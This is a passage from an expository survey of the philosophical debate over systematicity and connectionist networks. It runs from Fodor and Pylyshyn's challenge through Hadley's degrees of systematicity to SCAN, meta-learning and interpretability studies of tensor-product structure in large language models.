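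He is right about which alternatives matter, but he applies the first requirement rather generously, at least to his own work. His experiment produced a set of weights that worked, but he didn't identify the property that made them work. Smolensky came closer to meeting the requirement, because he stated the conditions on role patterns under which the network can recover every part.

Chalmers suggested that P might be innate, or that development might tend towards it from many starting points. Other philosophers had already tried to explain systematicity by evolution, and Lormand had replied to them in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*. An insect might have only four thoughts: that warm food is near, that cold food is near, that warm water is near and that cold water is near. Evolution could have given it a separate node for each. But people have vast numbers of thoughts, which differ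 from person to person, so evolution can't have installed them one by one. It could only have installed an architecture that makes them systematic. This argument rules out an innate list of nodes, but it doesn't rule out Chalmers's suggestion, because P would itself be a feature of such an architecture.

McLaughlin's 1993 paper made the demand for necessity part of the definition of systematicity. On his account, as Hadley reports it, a thinker is systematic only if its cognitive architecture causally ensures that it can have an attitude towards aRb exactly when it can have the same attitude towards bRa. Hadley thought the attitudes needed some restriction. For instance, someone who can believe that Kim sees a tree may not be able to believe that a tree sees Kim, though anyone who understands one sentence can make some sense of the other. He also doubted that young children meet the definition,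 since they seem to be only partly systematic at some stages of learning to talk.

McLaughlin argued that neither Chalmers's nor Elman's results were counterexamples to Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 position. He objected that Chalmers's network ignored subtleties of real passivization, such as changes in the verb's ending, and that training had produced the link between actives and passives. Hadley thought the first objection just set a higher standard, since Fodor and Pylyshyn's examples were about rearranging constituents and McLaughlin didn't deny that the network could, in effect, do that. Hadley answered the second by saying that the same weights might be innate in an evolved animal.

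Much of this depends on whether a network's weights belong to its architecture. If the architecture is only units and links in general, it ensures almost nothing, and no trained network could satisfy McLaughlin's definition, however well it performed. But if it includes the weights, some networks do ensure systematicity.

### What classicists assume

May classicists include the equivalent of the weights? Smolensky charged in 1994 that they get systematicity by stipulation, because they make it part of what they mean by a symbol system and refuse to derive it from anything more basic.

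Hadley thought this was unfair, because classicists did have the outline of a theory. Classical systems have complex symbols and algorithms that operate on the constituents of those symbols, and researchers in artificial intelligence had written many such algorithms for small fragments of language. McLaughlin even admitted that the classical explanation still relied on details yet to be supplied. But Hadley then used the algorithms to object to the argument from law. An expression's constituents produce systematic thought only if the right algorithms are in place, and nothing in Fodor and McLaughlin's argument shows that nature had to provide those algorithms. If classicists may assume the right algorithms, connectionists may assume the right weights, since natural selection could have produced either.

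A simple case supports Hadley. A classical machine's grammar could have one list of names for subjects and another for objects, with "John" only on the first and "Mary" only on the second. The machine could represent that John loves Mary, and in doing so it would produce tokens of "John", "loves" and "Mary", as Fodor and McLaughlin require. But it couldn't represent that Mary loves John, so it would be classical without being systematic.

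The obvious repair is to require that every name on one list also be on the other. But that only restates the fact to be explained, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had refused to accept such a postulate from connectionists for that reason. A classicist might reply that a single list is the simplest and most natural design, but a connectionist can say the same of a network that binds any filler to any role by one rule of multiplication. By the standard of the argument from law, then, neither side has explained systematicity, so that argument gives no reason to prefer classicism to connectionism.

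In *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism*, Antony (1991) judged Fodor and Pylyshyn's inference from systematicity to classical architecture to be an invalid inference to the best explanation. But he accepted that explaining systematicity was an important empirical challenge for connectionists.

Nearly two decades later, McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, defended that challenge against people who denied that thought is systematic or said they didn't understand the claim. He spelled out the notion of systematicity to show that thought has it, but expressly set aside the attempts to meet the challenge. His defence therefore supports the premise that there is something to explain. Chalmers had accepted that premise, but Niklasson and van Gelder had disputed part of it. Hadley reports that they questioned whether people are systematic in the inferences they draw, and whether Fodor and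 Pylyshyn's notion of systematicity was clear enough to work with.

### A language of thought in another notation

Perhaps the networks succeed because they have a language of thought after all. Lormand illustrated this possibility in *Connectionist Languages of Thought* by imagining little people in the head who write mental sentences on tiny blackboards. When the boards fill up, they replace each sentence with a simple abbreviation, which they expand again when they need to draw an inference. The abbreviations have no parts, but the system as a whole clearly uses a language of thought, because the language of thought hypothesis requires only that enough mental symbols have parts, not that all of them do.

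Lormand thought the networks van Gelder described were in the same position. Suppose one of them stores the belief that a cup contains coffee and white sugar. The compressed pattern might be unlike the one for a can containing coffee and white sugar, and almost identical to the one for "Sonny drinks more coffee than Cher". To plan breakfast, the network would first have to regenerate symbols for the cup and its contents and keep them linked, which amounts to writing out the sentence.

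The premise about similarity is weak. Van Gelder had cited evidence that patterns for similar structures tend to lie close together, and in a tensor product this follows from the construction, since replacing "cup" with "can" changes only one term of the sum. Reversing the signs in a grid also shows that a general rule can apply to a compressed pattern without expanding it. But planning breakfast is much harder than swapping two names, and Chalmers's network did nothing like it.

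Another of Lormand's examples, adapted from the philosopher Martin Davies, is a drinks machine that takes four kinds of coin. A round coin buys coffee and a square one buys tea; if the coin is red the drink comes with milk, and if it is blue it comes without. The machine is systematic, because if it can handle "coffee with milk" and "tea without milk", it has all the mechanisms it needs for the other two orders. Davies argued that each coin is therefore a complex symbol. Lormand disagreed, because the roundness and redness of a coin are in the same place, and he required the parts of a complex symbol to be separate in space or time, as the words of a sentence are. He feared that without this requirement the language of thought hypothesis would follow almost trivially from systematicity and could no longer turn out false.

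The coins are also a problem for van Gelder. If concatenation means putting symbols next to each other, then a round red coin is non-concatenative, but a classicist can still count it as a sentence in an unusual script. Van Gelder's official definition is broader, since it lets a token of the part be any "portion or feature" of the whole. On that definition the coin is concatenative, and a genuine alternative could not have even a feature that stands for coffee. It is then hard to see what its processes could respond to. A tensor product is a borderline case. The grid contains no pattern for John, but it yields John when multiplied by the agent pattern, and one could call that a feature of the grid. Whether that feature is a token of John depends partly on how one uses the word "token".

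Aydede argued that a language of thought does not require concatenation. He kept the two defining conditions from the 1988 paper, structured representations and processes sensitive to their structure, and neither mentions concatenation. He compared the case to formal logic, which one can define without choosing a notation. A notation needs distinct basic symbols, and operations that build complex sentences from simpler ones in a way that a mechanical procedure can undo. Writing symbols in a row meets these requirements, and a tensor product could too. Aydede concluded that Fodor and McLaughlin were wrong to deny that Smolensky's representations have syntactic structure, and that van Gelder was wrong to think that such representations fall outside the language of thought.

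Aydede did not mean that these networks merely implement a classical system. In computer science, an implementation is a complete mapping from one particular architecture to another, as when a compiler turns a Pascal program into machine code. The language of thought is a condition that many architectures could satisfy, not a particular architecture. A network that satisfied it in a new way would be a new kind of language-of-thought model, and Aydede thought it would be a remarkable contribution. He left open whether any network did so, because he thought nobody yet knew whether processes could be sensitive to structure without explicit tokens of the parts.

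Lormand and Aydede both conclude that successful connectionist models would have a language of thought, but for incompatible reasons. Lormand says that the models must at some point produce symbols with separate parts, and Aydede says that they needn't. If Aydede's definition is right, classicists can say that any network meeting his two conditions has a language of thought, but they must give up the claim about physical structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn made in 1988. Giving up that claim would concede most of what van Gelder and Chalmers wanted, since they set out to refute it.

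### Compositionality and the rest of the mind

Chalmers also asked what would follow if he was wrong and every compositional network did implement a classical system. He imagined two behaviourists, Fido and Pavlovian, when cognitive psychology was new. They point out that conditioning is a well-established fact. They argue that cognitivists can either ignore it and have a defective theory of the mind, or accept it, in which case cognitivism is just a way of implementing behaviourism. In a footnote, they also borrow the argument from law, claiming that cognitivist models must be inadequate because they allow conditioning but don't make it necessary.

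Chalmers thought it was a mistake to treat compositionality as if it were the whole of the mind. Any theory of the mind has to account for conditioning, for example, and that account may resemble the behaviourists' even if the rest of the theory does not. Similarly, compositionality matters a great deal in language but seems relatively unimportant in perception, categorization, motor control and memory, so a network that handled sentences classically could still work quite differently elsewhere.

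This works against the conclusion that connectionism as a whole would be mere implementation. It does less damage to Fodor and Pylyshyn's position on thought, since they had already allowed that some mental processes might be statistical and left those to the connectionists. Even for such processes, McLaughlin and Warfield (1994) argued in *The allure of connectionism reexamined* that the evidence then available did not show networks to be far better than classical systems at modelling how people learn to recognize patterns.

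## Whether networks generalize systematically

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn asked what kind of architecture ensures that a mind able to think one thought can also think related ones. Their challenge was not about learning, since the question is the same whether a mind is born with its architecture or acquires it. But connectionists usually train their networks, and by 1990 several had cited a network's success on new sentences as evidence against Fodor and Pylyshyn. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, replied that the strength of this evidence depends on how much the new sentences differ from those used in training.

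### Hadley's three degrees

Hadley distinguished three degrees of systematicity by comparing the test sentences with the training sentences:

- **Weak systematicity.** The network handles new sentences, but only after training has shown it every word in every position that the grammar allows. For example, it has met "John" and "Mary" as both subjects and objects, though never in the sentence "John loves Mary".
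- **Quasi-systematicity.** The network also handles new sentences that contain another sentence, as long as each word in the inner sentence has held the same position in some simple sentence. It can cope with "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom" because it has already met "Tom" as an object in "Jane saw Tom".
- **Strong systematicity.** The network handles words in positions they never held in training. If "Mary" has only ever been a subject, it can still process "John loves Mary". Hadley later required the same for embedded sentences, such as "Tom knows that John loves Mary".

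Hadley examined six models and argued that none had shown strong systematicity. Steven Phillips, in *Strong Systematicity within Connectionism*, lists them as the models of Chalmers, Elman, Pollack and Smolensky, one by James McClelland and Alan Kawamoto, and one by Mark St. John and McClelland. Hadley objected that either the training set almost certainly contained every word in every position, or the codes for the words already carried information about grammar. Both objections apply to Chalmers's passivization network.

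Hadley sometimes had to argue from probability, because researchers had not always reported which sentences they used for training. After training on 1,750 of 2,000 possible sentences, St. John and McClelland's network assigned the right meaning to 97% of the remaining 250. Each of the language's ten nouns was the subject of 200 sentences. Training could have missed a noun in that position only if all 200 of its sentences were among the 250 test sentences, which is extremely unlikely if St. John and McClelland picked them at random. Elman first trained his network on 10,000 simple sentences, though its ten nouns and twelve verbs allowed at most 1,320 different ones.

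This argument shows that the tests were too easy, not that the networks would have failed harder ones. Most of the modellers weren't trying to demonstrate strong systematicity.

### Niklasson and van Gelder's answer

Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?*, did try. They also proposed a simpler scale, on which a network reaches a level if it can process test sentences with that kind of novelty:

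- Level 0: nothing is new, because every test sentence was in the training set.
- Level 1: the sentences are new, but each symbol has held the same position in training.
- Level 2: at least one symbol is in a position it never held in training.
- Level 3: at least one symbol never appeared in training at all.
- Level 4: the sentences have a different depth of embedding from any in training.
- Level 5: a new symbol appears at a new depth.

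Hadley's strong systematicity doesn't match any one of these levels exactly, but Niklasson and van Gelder thought level 3 was harder to reach.

Their network had to rewrite "A implies B" as "not A or B", and the reverse. A could be p, q, r or s. B could be one of these symbols, or two of them joined by "implies" or "or". This gives 4 choices for A and 4 + (2 × 4 × 4) = 36 for B, which makes 144 pairs of formulas and 288 inferences, counting both directions. Without s, there are 3 × 21 × 2 = 126 inferences.

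Niklasson and van Gelder trained the network on those 126 inferences and tested it on the other 162, all of which contained s. The network got every one right. They repeated the experiment with five sets of random starting weights and got the same result each time.

For a second test, they withheld s only from positions to the left of a connective. Training could include "p implies s" but not "s implies q" or "p implies (s or q)". This left 168 inferences for training, and the network again handled all 288 in each of five runs. This appears to be strong systematicity. They said the challenge had been "unambiguously met", although they had not shown the network could reach levels 4 and 5.

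### The code for s

Niklasson and van Gelder thought a network couldn't handle a new symbol if the symbol's code was completely unfamiliar. They compared this to asking a person to use the word "zork" without saying whether it is a noun or a verb. So they trained a separate network, a RAAM, to encode each symbol together with its class, which was "proposition" for p, q and r and "connective" for "implies" and "or". After training, they gave the RAAM a new pattern for s along with the code for "proposition", and used the resulting hidden pattern as the code for s. The main network had never trained on s, but it had trained on the codes of other symbols in the same class.

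In the paper's own analysis of a smaller version of the network, the hidden patterns for formulas containing s lay between those for formulas with familiar symbols, so the network was filling a gap between known cases. Hadley objected to this fortunate placement, to the markers of grammatical role, and to the training on every combination of the other symbols. *Constituent similarity and systematicity* (Phillips, 2000) reports that Hadley judged the network a borderline case.

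Niklasson and van Gelder built the information that s is a proposition into the symbol's code. Giving the network this information seems fair, since a child who hears "this is an otter" also learns what kind of word "otter" is. But the child learns this from the rest of the sentence, and a word's sound or spelling doesn't generally reveal its role. In *Are feedforward and recurrent networks systematic?* (1998), Phillips gave the example of "John dogs Mary", where a reader who knows "dogs" only as a noun can still tell that it is what John does to Mary.

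Phillips therefore tested networks in which each word had its own unit, so the codes for different words were unrelated. In a feedforward network, where signals pass straight from input to output, a separate output unit had to detect each word in each position. If "Mary" never appears as an object in training, the unit for Mary-as-object is trained only on examples in which it should stay off, so it doesn't learn when to come on.

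A simple recurrent network, the kind Elman used, did better on one task, in which it received two names in succession and had to repeat them in order. Phillips used five names and kept one of them out of second place during training. After 200 training examples, the network repeated that name correctly in every test. It used the same units and weights for both positions, so what it learned about a name in first place carried over to second place.

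But the network lost this ability when Phillips gave it two names and then a signal to output either the first or the second. With 20 hidden units, it learned all 40 training sequences in each of ten runs, but it never gave the right answer when the withheld name was in second place and was the one to output. Repeating a pair only requires the network to output names in the order they arrived, while this task requires it to select a name from either position at the same point in the sequence. The network had to learn to select from each position with separate weights, and training the weights for the first position did not improve those for the second. Phillips argued that the same problem affects several related designs, including RAAM.

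This result applies only to standard networks. In 1994, Phillips built a recurrent network with Smolensky's tensor products in its wiring. Its words also had unrelated codes, and it answered questions such as who performed an action. It answered 92% of questions about new combinations correctly even when no noun had appeared as both agent and patient in training, and 100% when at least three of the five nouns had appeared in both roles. Phillips compared the role patterns to the variables of a classical system, so the network's success again raises the question of whether it merely implements one.

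Phillips doubted that similar codes acquired through earlier learning could explain how people generalize. If told that John painted the chair aka, an English speaker who has never met this word, which is Japanese for "red", can still answer "aka" when asked what colour the chair is. Phillips argued that the speaker can't have learned beforehand to represent "aka" like other colour words. A connectionist could reply that the sentence identifies "aka" as a colour word, but the network would then need some way of using that context, which the ready-made codes had left out.

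### How systematic are people?

All these tests assume that people would pass them. Hadley's evidence came from children learning nouns. He cited a 1974 study by Katz, Baker and Macnamara, in which children understood newly learned nouns in sentences within minutes. As an illustration, he described a girl at the zoo who hears her mother say "look at the otter", asks what an otter is, and soon says "this otter is chasing the other one", using the word as a subject without ever having heard it in that position.

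But Hadley later acknowledged that children are only partly systematic when they begin to talk. The child-language researcher David Ingram had told him that children pass through stages much like Hadley's three degrees of systematicity. Strong systematicity is therefore a good standard for competent speakers but a doubtful one for beginners. Ingram's observation also counts against any claim that minds are fully systematic from the start.

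Van Gelder and Niklasson (1994), in *Classicalism and Cognitive Architecture*, questioned whether adults reason systematically. Their example was modus tollens, the inference from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A". If people reason by operations that respond only to logical form, someone who can draw one such inference should be able to draw them all. But in a 1983 study of psychologists, biologists and physicists, only 41% recognized the inference as valid when it was about P and Q. In another group, 69% recognized it when it was about whether a dog called Rex was a terrier.

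They found the same pattern in the psychologist Peter Wason's card task. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Very few people choose the 7, although an A on its back would break the rule. People often do much better with a familiar rule, such as "anyone drinking beer must be over 19".

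A classicist can say that people have the general rule but that limits on memory or attention interfere with their use of it. Van Gelder and Niklasson answered that Fodor and Pylyshyn had declined to rely on this distinction between competence and performance, and that nobody had explained how such limits would produce these particular errors. Their objection is strong against the claim that inference is systematic, but much weaker against the original example about John and the girl, since a scientist who fails the abstract test can presumably still understand each of its sentences.

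There is also evidence that people can reason from structure alone. In *Systematicity* (1997), Phillips and Halford described an experiment with four nonsense words and two shapes. Each pairing of a word with a shape predicted another word. Unknown to the participants, the words stood for the corners of a square and the shapes for horizontal and vertical moves between them. Each new task kept this structure but changed all the words and shapes.

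After seeing two of the eight combinations, someone who knew the structure could work out the other six. By the fourth task, 12 participants averaged 2.00 errors on their first pass through the eight. Without using the structure, they could have noticed only that no word predicted itself and no combination repeated, and their expected number of errors would have been 3.34. The group was small, but the words were nonsense, so participants could not have been drawing on familiar content. Human reasoning therefore seems to depend on both structure and content, and a network that ignored content altogether would be a poor model of it.

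### SCAN and meta-learning

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni got results like Phillips's on a larger scale, using a benchmark they published called SCAN. It has about 20,000 commands that a network must turn into sequences of actions, such as two jumps for "jump twice". Recurrent networks trained on a random 80% of the commands got more than 99% of the rest right. But when Lake and Baroni trained networks on "jump" only by itself, along with the full range of commands for other verbs such as "walk" and "run", the networks got only about 1% of the new commands containing "jump" right. In Hadley's terms, these networks were weakly systematic at best.

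Five years later, Lake and Baroni changed the training instead of the architecture. They took a standard transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, and trained it on many small artificial languages. Each language had four words for coloured discs and three words for operations on them. For example, if "fep" means a red disc and "blicket" means "three times", then "fep blicket" means three red discs. The network received a few worked examples and a new phrase as a single input, and had to produce the discs for the phrase. One disc word appeared only by itself in the examples, so the network had to apply operations to that word without having seen an example of this. Lake and Baroni called the method meta-learning for compositionality, because the network learns how to pick up a new language from examples. The network gave the systematic answer about 82% of the time,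 compared with about 81% for people who did the same kind of task without the special training.

Lake and Baroni presented this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Michael Goodale and Salvador Mascarenhas disagreed in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They pointed out that the languages in the main comparison with people all had the same three operations and differed only in which words and colours went with them. In their own tests, the network had trouble learning operations even slightly different from those in training, and it was unsystematic even on many problems of the kind it had trained on. Changing symbols arbitrarily could affect its answers, though it should have made no difference. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) also concludes that networks still lack human-like systematic compositionality.

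These failures come from a network that Lake and Baroni trained specially on disc languages. Neither they nor the 2018 results for recurrent networks show that current large language models would fail the same tests. But the everyday success of large language models doesn't show that they are strongly systematic either. Their training text is so large that it probably contains every common word in every ordinary position, so they could handle most new sentences with only weak systematicity. A test of strong systematicity needs unfamiliar words, or some other way to control for what was in the training text.

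### Behaviour and explanation

Goodale and Mascarenhas raised another objection that would apply even if Lake and Baroni's network had made no mistakes. They imagine a language with four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind that stored these as a list could use all four perfectly, but the list wouldn't explain why every mind that speaks the language has all four rather than just three. Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that a symbolic analysis does explain this, because the four sentences are all the ways of combining two terms with one relation.

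*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) draws a similar distinction and notes that Fodor and Pylyshyn defined compositionality as a property of mental representations. Under their 1988 dilemma, a systematic network is a counterexample only if it doesn't implement a classical architecture, and checking this requires examining its representations.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, did this for seven large language models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Smolensky, one of the co-authors, had proposed tensor products as a way to design networks. The new hypothesis was that ordinary networks arrive at them through training. To test it, the researchers approximated a model's internal pattern with the formula

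W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where each f is a pattern for a word or other item, each r is a pattern for its role, and W and b stretch and shift the result to fit the model's own units. They chose these values to match the model's patterns as closely as possible. Then they put the formula's output in place of the model's pattern and let the rest of the model run. Its behaviour remained largely unchanged. In the most detailed analysis, of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b, this worked for arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

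McCoy and colleagues also edited the patterns to test whether the model uses this structure, which a close fit alone wouldn't prove. In the pattern for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they changed the role of "clever" from describing the subject to describing the object. The model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is good evidence that the role patterns affect what the model does.

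Another result bears directly on Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to role features, that a unit for John-as-agent has nothing to do with one for John-as-patient. The researchers fitted their formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. If the model had a separate, unrelated code for each combination of word and role, the formula could not have predicted the missing one. The result shows that the model combines words with roles in a regular way. It does not demonstrate strong systematicity, because the model's training text almost certainly included "scientist" as a subject.

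McCoy and colleagues conclude that symbolic structure matters for intelligent behaviour, since networks acquire it even when nobody designed them to have it. Their finding partly provides the explanation that Goodale and Mascarenhas ask for, because it explains why a network that combines any word with any role by one formula would represent both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". But it doesn't explain why training produces such a network. The large models learned from human language, which is already systematic, so they may have taken the structure from their data. The same structure also appeared in small networks that had learned only to manipulate lists of symbols, without any human language, though these tasks still required the networks to keep track of each item's position.
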